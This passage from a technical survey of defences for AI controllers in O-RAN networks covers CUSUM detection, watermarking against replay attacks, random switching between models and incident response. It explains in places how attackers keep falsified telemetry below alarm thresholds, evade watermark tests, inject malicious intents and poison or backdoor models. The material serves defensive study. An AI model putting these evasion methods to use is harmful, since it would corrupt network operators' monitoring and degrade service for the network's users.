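The test keeps a running sum $S_k$, which starts at zero. At each step, it adds the new score $z_k$ and subtracts a fixed bias $b$. If $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the test raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. The bias must be larger than the average score during normal operation, or the sum will keep growing until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold.

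For the cell-load example, let $z_k$ be the size of the residual in percentage points, $b=4$ and $\tau=11$. With normal forecast errors, these settings give a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%, similar to the test on single readings. An attacker starts reporting low loads at step 2:

| Step | Residual | Calculation | Sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | max(0, 0 + 3 − 4) | 0 | No |
| 2 | 8 | max(0, 0 + 8 − 4) | 4 | No |
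| 3 | 6 | max(0, 4 + 6 − 4) | 6 | No |
| 4 | 7 | max(0, 6 + 7 − 4) | 9 | No |
| 5 | 8 | max(0, 9 + 8 − 4) | 13 | Yes |

No residual reached 10.3, so a test on single readings would have missed the attack. An rApp that receives readings every 15 minutes would get the alarm 45 minutes after the first false reading and would make three decisions on false data before then. An xApp with a 100-millisecond loop would get the alarm after 0.3 seconds.

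Operators can choose $b$ and $\tau$ by calculation or by trial on historical data. Murguia and Ruths calculate the threshold for a desired false-alarm rate from a statistical model of the process. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) notes that this calculation assumes attack-free data and residuals that follow a bell curve. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of attacks on water networks, adjusts both settings on historical data until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. Trial on historical data would be safer for cell load, whose forecast errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve closely.

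An operator can also run a separate CUSUM for each reading, as *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) suggests. An alarm then points to a particular cell or measurement, but the total number of false alarms rises with the number of tests.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

A stealthy attack changes the readings without causing an alarm, or without causing noticeably more alarms than usual. In the worst case, the attacker knows the forecast and the detector's settings, and keeps every residual at the largest value that won't trigger an alarm.

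CUSUM limits how much the attacker can do this way. Each new sum is at least the old sum plus $z_k-b$, so avoiding an alarm over $n$ steps requires

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\;\le\; nb+\tau$$

In the cell-load example, with 96 readings a day, the test on single readings allows residuals that add up to about 989 points a day, or 10.3 per reading. CUSUM allows 395 points a day, or about 4.1 per reading, which is 60% less at a similar false-alarm rate. However, CUSUM alone allows one jump of 15 points when its sum is zero, so the operator should run both tests to block both the large jump and the long series of moderate errors.

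Murguia and Ruths extended this comparison from residuals to physical damage. For both the chi-squared test and CUSUM, they calculated an upper bound on how far an attack could push a process from normal without raising an alarm, and illustrated the results with a simulated chemical reactor. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes CUSUM's bounds as tighter than those of a test on single readings.

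CUSUM is weaker against attacks that start and stop. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that CUSUM mainly suits persistent changes, and that an attacker can keep the sum low by alternating active and quiet periods. In the example, the attacker could report a load 10 points too low once every three readings and match the forecast in between. The sum would go from 6 to 2 to 0, and the cycle would repeat. One false reading may be enough to put a busy cell to sleep, so a small daily total does not guarantee little harm.

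The most serious gap appears when the forecast is based on false readings. Suppose the forecast is the previous reported load. The true load stays at 60%, but the attacker lowers the reported load by 4 points every 15 minutes. Each residual is 4 points, too small to raise CUSUM's sum above zero. After two and a half hours, the reported load is 20%.

A forecast based on the same hour in previous weeks, or on neighbouring cells that the attacker does not control, would not drift with the attacker's reports. A detector could also check the direction of the residuals. In this attack the reported load is below the forecast ten times in a row, which would happen by chance in about one in 1,000 sequences of ten if each direction were equally likely. *Model-based Randomness Monitor* uses this idea to prevent an attacker from keeping the residuals on one side. The check would need a forecast that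 allows for time of day, because load falls for hours every night.

Later work on power grids also supports combining tests, because the two tests it compared failed under different conditions. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, a CUSUM on forecast errors perfectly separated sudden, lasting attacks from normal data, including the attack that the consistency check had missed. A test of whether the estimated state fitted the grid's normal operating patterns did better on attacks that built up gradually. The two tests had similar false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 5.3%, so the difference did not come from a looser threshold.

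### Learned sequence models and the multi-layer framework

A learned sequence model can recognise combinations and changes over time that nobody wrote into a formula. It needs more computing time than the other detectors, as well as training data and regular updates. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reduces the training work by using TimesFM, a general forecasting model, as a second detector. TimesFM reliably caught attacks that the researchers had designed to get past a chi-squared test. An attacker who knew about TimesFM could design attacks against both detectors, and this result does not show how well the pair would work against them.

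Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues ran the most directly relevant O-RAN test in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (December 2025). Their framework protects a near-real-time RIC by checking incoming messages, telemetry and the code of running xApps. They tested it on FlexRIC, a software version of the near-real-time RIC, connected to a commercial network emulator.

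The message check searches every message from the base stations for the signatures of 100 known attacks. It found all of them in the test, as expected of a search for exact patterns, but it cannot recognise new attacks or rewritten versions of known ones. Checking the messages that carry telemetry took an average of 0.13 milliseconds.

The code check is the hash challenge described in the discussion of O-RAN's access controls. It detected every code injection in the test and took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte after the first run. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that malicious code could keep a clean copy of the application to answer the challenge while running other code.

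For telemetry, the framework uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It processes ten records at a time. Each record contains a phone's throughput, resource use and packet rate in both directions, along with the time and the phone's identifier. The emulated network had 50 phones, which reported once a second. To simulate an attack, the researchers multiplied the average and spread of selected phones' measurements by 1.2 to 1.5.

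The LSTM detected between 97.99% and 99.40% of falsified records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of normal ones. Three other types of neural network also detected more than 97.9%. The fastest, a small convolutional network, took 0.05 milliseconds per record, compared with 0.15 for the LSTM, but raised more false alarms.

These figures describe one kind of attack, and the training data contained examples of it. The 20% increase was the smallest change tested. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss slow, stealthy poisoning and may raise false alarms if its training data does not cover normal conditions well. Including phone identifiers could also have helped the model recognise the phones the researchers chose to attack, but those identifiers would not help it detect attacks on a live network.

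The detector writes records that pass its check to a database, where other xApps read them. This protects against a dishonest base station or an altered link, but a malicious xApp with write access could still change a record afterward.

The message and telemetry checks delayed the data by an average of 7.3 milliseconds with 50 phones and 76.7 milliseconds with 500. An xApp that acts once a second can easily tolerate the longer delay, but it would take up about three-quarters of a 100-millisecond loop. The framework lets very fast xApps read unchecked telemetry instead.

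### Why most alarms are false

A controller that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day. If a detector checks one window of telemetry for each decision and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will produce about 8,640 false alarms a day, too many for a team of people to investigate.

The few genuine alarms are hard to find among them. Let $p$ be the share of windows under attack, $d$ the share of attacked windows that the detector catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is correct is

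$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

If one window in 10,000 is under attack and the detector catches 95% of those, the probability is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.9\%$$

Of roughly 8,700 alarms a day, about 82 would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate would raise that share far more than improving detection, because even perfect detection would add only four correct alarms a day.

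| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,639 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 864 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 86 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 90% |

The table assumes that detection stays at 95%, although a stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks. It also assumes that one window in 10,000 is attacked, which is a high rate for most networks.

The same arithmetic applies to Alimohammadi and colleagues' LSTM. Fifty phones reporting once a second produce 4.32 million records a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per record would give about 430 false alarms a day, or about 4,300 with 500 phones. A slow loop has the same problem if it covers enough cells. An rApp that receives readings from 400 cells every 15 minutes handles 38,400 a day, so a 1% rate would give 384 false alarms.

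### Overlapping windows

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent and each had a 1% probability, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. With the 100-millisecond controller, such a run would occur less than once a day.

Windows of telemetry usually overlap. If each window contains ten readings and starts one reading after the previous one, consecutive windows share nine. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026), which looks for attacks in computer logs, uses windows of this kind and notes that one malicious log entry can cause up to ten consecutive windows to count as malicious. A strange but harmless reading can likewise cause ten false alarms.

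Suppose all false alarms come about this way. If one reading in 1,000 is strange, or about 864 a day, 1% of windows will raise a false alarm. Each strange reading causes a run of ten alarms, so waiting for three in a row would still leave about 864 false incidents a day, not the fewer than one calculated by assuming independence.

The operator could require alarms from three windows with no readings in common. This would take three seconds in a 100-millisecond loop with ten readings per window, compared with 1.2 seconds for three overlapping windows. Even separate windows are not fully independent, because a broken counter or a passing train can affect all three. An alarm from different data, such as a neighbouring cell's load, is better supporting evidence than another alarm from the same cell.

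### Telling an attack from a change in traffic or a fault

A detector can correctly flag a change in telemetry even when nobody has attacked the network. New housing, a holiday or a software update can make normal readings look suspicious. Reiss and colleagues found that a cell-switching model lost accuracy as usage patterns changed, and a detector trained on the same data would lose accuracy too.

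Radio conditions also make manipulated telemetry harder to identify. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that fading, movement and jamming all reach the near-real-time RIC as changes in the reported measurements. Their testbed did not include radio effects, so the low false-alarm rate they measured there may not hold outdoors.

Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies*, faced this problem with real radio equipment. Their xApp raises an alarm if the share of the last $N$ data blocks that arrived with errors exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, an ordinary change in the radio channel looks like jamming. They therefore calibrate the threshold and $N$ separately for each base station, using data recorded while another instrument, such as a spectrum analyser, confirms that there is no jammer.

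With longer windows, the xApp detected more jamming at the same false-alarm rate. With a window of 10,000 blocks, it detected more than half of the jamming, both when the jammer transmitted continuously and when it switched on and off every 100 milliseconds. If the base station sends one block per millisecond, that window covers ten seconds, much longer than an xApp's control loop. Weak jamming was the hardest to detect, but it did little harm to the connection.

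Data from a separate part of the network can help identify the cause. If a cell reports a sudden fall in load at six in the evening, the operator can check how much traffic the core network is carrying for that cell's phones. If that traffic has also fallen, the report is probably true. If it has not, the cell is reporting false data, though the cause could be a broken counter rather than manipulation. The table lists signs that would help tell the explanations apart, but none is conclusive.

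| What to check | Change in traffic | Fault | False telemetry from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the core network | Agrees with the report | Disagrees if only the counter is broken | Disagrees |
| Neighbouring cells | Often change too | May gain phones if the cell has failed | No change until the controller acts on the false report |
| Form of the readings | Plausible and varied | Often frozen, missing or impossible | Plausible, and may repeatedly favour one command |
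| Recent events | Holiday, concert or new buildings | Equipment alarm or software update | New application, account or write permission |

These checks will not detect an attacker who uses a group of phones to create real traffic, because the load reports are then true and match the core network's data.

The operator can also check whether a suspicious reading would change the controller's command. For the power-saving rApp, software could run the model once on the reported load and once on the forecast. If both runs give the same command, a person can review the alarm later. If the model would switch off a busy cell based on the reported load but not the forecast, a person needs to review the alarm before the command goes out. The response plan determines what to do next, and deliberate test signals can sometimes provide more evidence.

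Retraining the detector on recent readings gives an attacker a chance to poison it, but a detector that never updates will probably raise more false alarms each month. One compromise is to keep two forecasts, one that adapts and one based on data from a trusted period. When they diverge, someone should look for an explanation, such as new housing, before accepting the new pattern as normal.

### Malicious requests to an intent-based system

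Telemetry checks do not cover malicious requests to an intent-based system. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) argues that current systems can check a request's syntax but not its integrity before carrying it out.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs tested detectors for intent injection attacks. Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* describes a scenario in which an attacker with a stolen access key hides malicious requests among routine updates. The researchers' paper appears to be *On Identifying Adversarial Intent Injection in AI-Native 6G Networks*. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision-making in network control loops, lists Kantarci as one of that paper's authors.

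The researchers created 1,100 requests, partly with a language model. For the malicious ones, they wrote 20 basic attacks and made nine variants of each. In one variant, a rule that dropped traffic and logged the event became one that discarded the traffic and kept only limited logs. To imitate ambiguous cases, they relabeled 40 malicious requests as "benign" and 90 benign requests as "malicious".

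A filter based on 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious requests, although 96% of the requests it flagged had a malicious label. The researchers therefore looked at runs of up to six consecutive requests, reasoning that an attacker's timing might reveal the attack. They tested malicious requests that arrived at a steady average pace, at random, faster over time and slower over time.

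A detector trained on labelled examples caught between about 75% and 96% of the runs that contained a malicious request, depending on the attack's timing. Another detector, trained only on normal activity, caught more than any other method in three of the four timing patterns but missed about a third of the affected runs when the attack kept a steady pace. An earlier detector that judged each request separately caught roughly 50% to 60% of malicious cases.

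Sequences therefore seem to contain useful information, but the researchers created the requests and timing patterns themselves. An attacker who had watched the system could copy a legitimate user's pace. Help Net Security gives no false-alarm rate for the two sequence detectors, so it is unclear how many normal runs a person would have to review to find the malicious ones.

False alarms should be less of a burden here than for telemetry, because people and business systems submit far fewer requests than a network produces measurements. At 200 requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give reviewers two false alarms a day. But if the detector checked overlapping runs of six requests, one odd request could cause six alarms, which the system should show to the reviewer as one case.

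## Probing for tampering and varying the controller

Passive detectors compare telemetry with expected values, so an attacker who can supply those values can get past them. The simplest way to do this is to record telemetry during normal operation and send it again later, which is called a replay attack. An operator can counter this by adding secret randomness to the control loop, either as a small signal in the controller's actions or in the choice of which model controls the network.

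### Replay attacks and watermarks

The best-known replay attack on an industrial control system is the Stuxnet worm's, at Iran's uranium enrichment facility. Before each attack on the centrifuges, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then played them in a loop while it damaged the machines. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts this case and credits Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli with the first use of a watermark against replay, in a method they published in 2009.

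Some systems can detect a replay without a watermark. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that whether they can depends on how the controller and its forecast interact. A chi-squared test soon raises an alarm if small mismatches between the forecast and the replayed data grow over time, but the test is useless if they die away.

Dynamic watermarking covers this second kind of system:

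1. At each step, the controller draws a random number $e_k$ and keeps it secret.
2. It adds $e_k$ to the action that its policy has chosen.
3. The detector calculates how the next telemetry should respond to $e_k$.
4. If the response is missing over many steps, the detector raises an alarm.

Replayed telemetry contains the response to an old random number unrelated to the current one. The attacker may know how large the random numbers usually are, as long as their actual values stay secret.

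### How long detection takes

Suppose an xApp sets a cell's transmission power, and a fixed receiver reports the signal strength. The gain is one, because raising the power by 0.1 decibels raises the received signal by 0.1 decibels. The watermark has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e=0.1$ and the measurement noise has $\sigma_w=0.5$. After subtracting the expected signal, the detector has

$$y_k=e_k+w_k$$

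and calculates the average product of the watermark and the reading:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e_k\,y_k$$

For honest telemetry, this average should be $\sigma_e^2=0.01$. For replayed telemetry, it should be zero. Individual products vary much more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.052 for honest data and 0.051 for replayed data, so the detector needs many of them. An alarm threshold near 0.005 gives a 5% error each way when

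$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\,(0.052+0.051)}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 290$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. With a 100-millisecond loop, 290 samples take 29 seconds.

| Watermark deviation | Added variance in the signal | Samples needed | Time at 100 milliseconds | Time at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 1,100 | 110 seconds | 11 days |
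| 0.1 | 4% | 290 | 29 seconds | 3 days |
| 0.2 | 16% | 84 | 8 seconds | 21 hours |

A 5% error rate is too high for continuous use, since a test every 29 seconds would cause about 150 false alarms a day. Cutting both error rates to 0.1% takes about 1,010 samples, or 101 seconds, and brings false alarms below one a day. If the readings were noisier, with a noise deviation of 2 decibels, even the 5% test would take more than seven minutes.

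Small watermarks are unsuitable for the power-saving rApp, both for the reason in the last column of the table and because a cell is either on or off, so its actions can't be changed slightly. The operator could instead use rarer, larger probes, such as waking a sleeping capacity cell at a random time. If the cell fills with users even though the reported load was low, the report was probably false. For a cell that sleeps eight hours a day, one 15-minute probe loses about 3% of the sleeping time. An attack that begins just after a probe could continue until the next one.

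### What an undetected attacker can still do

A missing response reveals a replay, but an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the controller's policy could instead invent noise and simulate the whole system. Without a watermark, the sensor's reports would have exactly the same statistics as honest ones, so no detector that relied on those reports could tell the difference.

Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore use two tests. In their simplest case, the true state follows $x_{k+1}=ax_k+bu_k+w_{k+1}$, and the sensor reports $z_k$, which may be false. Let $g_k$ be the action that the policy chooses from those reports, and let $R_{k+1}=z_{k+1}-az_k-bg_k$ be the part of the new report that the last report and the policy's action do not explain. Over a long run, honest reports satisfy

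$$\text{average of }(R_{k+1}-be_k)^2=\sigma_w^2,\qquad \text{average of }R_{k+1}^2=b^2\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2$$

Let $v$ be the distortion that a dishonest sensor adds. Both equations hold only if $v$ is uncorrelated with the watermark. The sensor measures only the combined effect of watermark and noise and cannot separate them, so a distortion designed to cancel some of the noise would also be correlated with the watermark. Without this cancellation, any lasting distortion increases the average in the first equation. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that an attacker who passes both tests can add only a distortion whose average square is zero.

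This guarantee applies to an infinitely long run. An attacker who strikes in short bursts hardly changes a long average, and one who behaves honestly for months can't be detected until the attack starts. The operator therefore has to keep repeating the tests on a limited window of recent data and can never declare a sensor permanently honest. Satchidanandan and Kumar simulated a sensor that was honest until step 4,500, then estimated the noise and replaced it with noise of its own. Their test score rose steadily from about that point. The watermark in their simulation was as strong as the noise, but the one in the power example has only 4% of the noise's variance.

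The choice of test also affects how quickly an operator can detect a replay. In the power example, a replay would raise the first equation's average from 0.25 to 0.27, and detecting that rise at 5% error takes about 3,700 samples, compared with 290 for the correlation test. An operator could use the correlation test for replays and the slower tests for other false data.

*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) extends the zero-average-power guarantee to general linear systems, though still under specific attack models. This partly closes the gap it identifies between methods that handle many systems but assume a particular attack and methods that handle almost any attack but only on particular systems.

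### The cost in control quality

A watermark makes every action slightly wrong. For a stable system with a simple linear controller $u=fx$, Satchidanandan and Kumar give the average squared deviation from the target as

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2+b^2\sigma_e^2}{1-(a+bf)^2}$$

The watermark increases this variance by a fraction $b^2\sigma_e^2/\sigma_w^2$, which is 4% in the power example. The proof allows such a small increase only if the noise follows a bell curve. For other kinds of noise, it requires a watermark whose effect has the same distribution as the noise, which doubles the variance. Cell load is unlikely to have bell-curve noise, so an operator who wants the full guarantee might have to accept the doubled variance. The correlation test for replays does not require bell-curve noise.

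*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) finds the watermark that best exposes a replay while keeping the loss of control quality within a limit set by the operator. When a controller sets several things at once, the best watermark usually puts all its randomness into one combination of them. For an xApp that sets the power of ten cells, for example, the watermark might raise the power of some cells and lower that of others in fixed proportions. This is efficient when an attacker replays everything, but it could miss a replay limited to cells that the combination hardly affects. To guard against this, the operator could require a minimum watermark on every cell.

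Liu and colleagues also show how to learn the system's response during operation, and prove that the resulting watermark converges to the best one. Their proof assumes a linear system whose response stays fixed, but a mobile network's response changes with demand. For example, if a controller randomly gives a network slice one extra resource block, the slice's throughput should rise when its users are waiting for data but not when they are idle. A test that required a rise in both cases would flag genuine telemetry as a replay.

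Adding a watermark does not change which controller is best among the standard linear controllers used in this research, so engineers can calculate the resulting loss in performance directly. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) suggests that this convenience may explain why most watermarking studies use linear controllers. Neural-network controllers have no such guarantee, so an operator would have to measure performance with the watermark on, and might have to train the controller with it.

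### Attackers the watermark misses

An attacker who sees the actual commands, including the watermark, can simulate the correct response to them. Satchidanandan and Kumar assume an honest actuator, the part that carries out the command. In O-RAN, the base station carries out the command and reports the result, so a dishonest cell like the one in *Rogue Cell* would receive the watermark along with its instructions. The operator would have to look for the response in data the cell does not control, such as interference measured by neighbouring cells.

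A malicious xApp could also read the commands if they pass through a shared database. The watermark's secret numbers must be stored on the RIC, so the method depends on the platform being secure. Alimohammadi and colleagues also assume a secure platform for their framework, including the hash challenge, which similarly probes an application's code.

Watermarking is also weak against the small perturbations that fool neural networks. The attacker passes on live telemetry, which still contains the correct response to the watermark, but changes it slightly. Suppose the change in the power example is 0.05 decibels, up or down, and unrelated to the watermark. The correlation test would not detect this. The variance of the remaining noise would rise from 0.25 to 0.2525, but detecting that rise at 5% error would take about 220,000 samples, or six hours. The operator would also have to know the normal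 noise level to well within 1%.

The detector also misses jamming and artificial traffic, because the telemetry accurately records their effects. The detector must also check the same copy of the data that the controller reads, or an attacker could change the readings between the detector and the controller.

### Watermarks for learned and networked controllers

Recent work adjusts the strength of the watermark during operation. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, trained a reinforcement-learning policy to do this for machine tools. Its reward combines detection, energy use and control quality, so the policy learns to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when a replay seems likely. (They reserve the term "dynamic watermarking" for this adaptive kind.)

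The policy needs a running estimate of how likely an attack is. If $c_{j-1}$ is the previous probability, and the new evidence has likelihood $\kappa_1$ under attack and $\kappa_0$ otherwise, Bayes' rule gives

$$c_j=\frac{c_{j-1}\kappa_1}{c_{j-1}\kappa_1+(1-c_{j-1})\kappa_0}$$

If the probability of an attack is initially 1%, three pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely under attack raise it to 21%, and five raise it to 71%.

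Aftabi and colleagues tested DynaMark on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor. They report faster detection and less loss of control quality than with fixed watermarks. They also recommend capping the watermark's strength, because otherwise an attacker could deliberately arouse suspicion and make the defence itself disturb the machine.

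*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images. Because no simple formula describes how an image should change after a small extra movement, the team trained one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and another to predict how that list changes after each watermarked action. A multivariate CUSUM test accumulates the prediction errors. In their simulated task, the robot had to reach a target while avoiding a person's moving arm.

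This method could suit network telemetry, which also lacks an exact model. An operator could train a similar predictor on a trusted test network. The predictor's errors would add noise to the watermark test, so a poor predictor would require a stronger watermark or a longer test. Parameshwaran and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot observe the watermark. A compromised base station that receives the command could observe it, and using a learned model does not solve that problem.

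### Random choice between models

A moving-target defence varies the system so that an attack prepared for one version fails on another. An operator could switch between separately trained models, change which measurements they use, or vary settings such as the length of the telemetry window. *Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* (2023) applied the idea to a reinforcement-learning controller that decides which service requests to accept while trying to minimise power use. The defence adds uncertainty to make poisoning harder, and the paper reports that it made the controller more robust. The paper's headline figure, an admission rate above 80%, measures the controller's ordinary performance rather than the effect of the defence.

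A small game shows how random choice can help. An operator has models A and B, and an attacker has prepared one attack for each. The attack on A costs 10 cell-hours of lost capacity if A is in charge but only 2 if B is. The attack on B costs 6 against B and 1 against A. If the operator uses A with probability $p$, the two attacks have the same expected cost when

$$10p+2(1-p)=p+6(1-p)$$

which gives $p=4/13$, or about 31%.

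| Operator's choice | Cost of the attack on A | Cost of the attack on B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Always B | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| A 31% of the time, B otherwise | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Choosing between the models at random cuts the worst expected loss to about 4.5, from 6 when the operator always uses the safer model. Any other probability would make one of the attacks more damaging. The operator should also include the losses from each model's ordinary errors, since a model that often closes busy cells may not be worth using 31% of the time.

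The 4.5 is an average. An attacker who repeats the attack on A ten times, with a new random choice of model each time, has a 97% chance of encountering A at least once. If a single success would shut down a whole district, random choice offers little protection, and a fixed limit on the number of sleeping cells protects better.

The choice must also stay secret. If the attacker can see which model is in charge, each attack will match its model, and the expected loss becomes

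$$\tfrac{4}{13}\times 10+\tfrac{9}{13}\times 6\approx 7.2$$

This is worse than always using B. An attacker could learn the choice from the platform's records or infer it from the controller's decisions. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so switching models hourly would give the attacker plenty of time to try both attacks. Choosing a model again for each decision avoids this, but two models with different outputs might move the same phone back and forth between cells.

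### When attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was built for one model and also works on another. Suppose the attacker finds a third attack that causes a loss of 7 against A and 5 against B. The operator does best to reduce A's share to 14%, and the worst expected loss is then about 5.3, not much better than the 6 from always using B. If the new attack caused a loss of 6 or more against both models, choosing between them at random would bring no benefit.

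The black-box attack by Gajjar and colleagues relied on perturbations built against an imitation model also working on the real one. At the loosest limit on perturbation size, attacks built on their best imitation produced the desired rApp command 88% as often as attacks built on the real model. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the small perturbations transferred poorly from some imitations. Switching models may therefore help an operator more against small perturbations than against large ones.

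Using hardened copies of one model as the alternatives is unlikely to help much, since the attack by Gajjar and colleagues got past both the distilled and the adversarially trained xApp. If one version resists every attack better than the others, the operator should use it all the time.

An attacker facing several models could also try to prepare one universal perturbation that works on all of them, to avoid computing a new one each time the defender switches models.

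Models that read different data are a better choice. For example, an attacker who can alter only spectrograms would not affect the version of Chiejina and colleagues' xApp that used performance measurements, however similar the two neural networks were. This protection disappears if the attacker can write to a database that holds both kinds of data, as in that study.

Training data needs to be separate too, because any model trained on the same poisoned load records may learn the same mistake. But a backdoor from one vendor probably has no effect in an unrelated vendor's model, so switching between the two models would limit how often the trigger works, though it would also add a second vendor's model to the control loop.

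### Dynamic defences for xApps

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) tested a combined defence on an open-source O-RAN testbed. One xApp monitored performance figures, and a second used a learned model for detection. A malicious xApp altered those figures in real time to mislead the detection xApp.

The malicious xApp used two standard attacks. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack searches for a very small change that makes the model wrong, while the basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the model's error. The team's defence xApp combines three mechanisms:

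- Sequential anomaly detection looks for suspicious patterns across successive readings.
- An ensemble runs several neural networks and combines their answers.
- Gradient-based heuristics use the way a model's output responds to changes in its input.

| Condition | Accuracy without the defence | Result with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92% | Not given in the abstract |
| C&W attack | 16% | Up to 84% |
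| BIM attack | About 10% | 93% |

Under the C&W attack, the defence recovered as much as 89% of the lost accuracy. Even in that best case, the model was wrong 16% of the time, twice its normal error rate. The 93% for BIM is higher than the model's normal accuracy. The abstract calls it "attack detection accuracy", so it may measure something else, possibly how often the defence recognised a BIM attack.

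The abstract doesn't mention an attacker who adapted to the defence, so these figures are best read as results against attackers who ignore it. The defence is dynamic in that it responds during operation, but if the ensemble always combines the same networks in the same way, an attacker can treat it as one large model and look for a change that fools the combination. Using a secret random subset of the networks for each decision would make this harder, but only if attacks that fool some of the networks tend to fail on the others.

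A follow-up paper, *Securing O-RAN* (Kakani, Balannagari and colleagues, 2025), proposes security xApps that run inside the near-real-time RIC and can detect and quarantine a rogue xApp. Running there gives them fast access to telemetry but also puts them on the same platform as the attacker, so they need separate permissions and data that other xApps cannot alter.

### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. For example, an operator could add records for a nonexistent cell to the RIC's shared database and raise an alarm if any application tries to change them. False alarms should be rare, which is an advantage over statistical detectors, whose few correct alarms are often lost among false ones.

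The main weakness is that a careful attacker may never touch a decoy. A dishonest cell falsifies only its own reports, and a malicious xApp might change only the record of the cell it wants to affect. An application could also recognise a decoy cell because no phone ever moves to it and no controller ever sends it a command. A convincing decoy would need fake traffic and fake commands, which real controllers would have to ignore. A few decoy records take little effort to add and are worthwhile as an extra way to detect intruders who explore the database, but they cannot show that the remaining telemetry is true.

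## Responding while the network keeps running

When a detector or probe raises an alarm, the operator rarely knows at once whether an attack is under way. Most alarms are false, so shutting down the AI controller each time would lose much of its benefit. The operator instead needs a range of responses, from replacing one suspect reading to removing an application, and a rule for choosing among them. Lu and colleagues describe the aim as balancing security, continuity of service and use of resources.

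### From cleaning an input to replacing a model

The mildest response is to clean or replace the suspect input. Projection and autoencoders, as in *ORAN-DEFEND*, rebuild each window of telemetry before it reaches the model. The framework from Alimohammadi and colleagues instead drops the records that its detector flags. A controller that requires a complete set of readings then needs a substitute, such as a forecast or the last trusted value.

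Abera Ergu and Nguyen built RADAR (2025) to protect xApps that use reinforcement learning to allocate radio resources. As Alimohammadi and colleagues describe it, RADAR cleans adversarial inputs and retrains the model to maintain service quality under attack. They say it makes decisions more stable but give no figures. RADAR works inside a single xApp, so other applications may still act on the false data. Cleaning can help with the next decision, while retraining takes longer and can only protect later ones.

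If cleaning is not enough, the operator can limit what the controller may do, for instance by stopping it from switching off busy cells. A stronger step is to ignore new commands and hold the last safe setting. This takes almost no time, but the setting may not stay safe. If the rApp put both of a sector's capacity cells to sleep at 4 a.m., holding that setting until 8 a.m. could leave commuters with a congested coverage cell. A held setting should therefore have an expiry time.

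The next step is to hand control to a fallback controller, and then to isolate the application by revoking its permission to issue commands or blocking it completely. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that operators quickly block high-impact xApps, such as those that steer traffic, and let read-only xApps continue in a restricted mode during an investigation.

The strongest response is to restore an earlier version of the model. This can undo recent poisoning, but an older version from the same vendor may contain the same backdoor. It may also handle current traffic less well if usage has changed since it was trained.

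| Response | Time it takes | Service it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or replace the input | About 7 milliseconds for 50 phones and 77 for 500 in Alimohammadi and colleagues' tests, including detection | Slightly worse decisions when the substitute is inaccurate |
| Limit the allowed actions | A few comparisons, if the independent data is already at hand | Some energy saving, when the limit blocks a harmless command |
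| Hold the last safe setting | Almost none after the alarm | Little at first, then more as traffic changes |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | One loop or less, if the fallback is already running | 5 to 13 percentage points of energy saving for the power-saving rApp |
| Isolate the application | Up to 5 seconds to find altered code, if checks run every 5 seconds | Everything the application did, until something replaces it |
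| Roll back the model | Probably minutes or more, including tests | Any accuracy gained since the older version |

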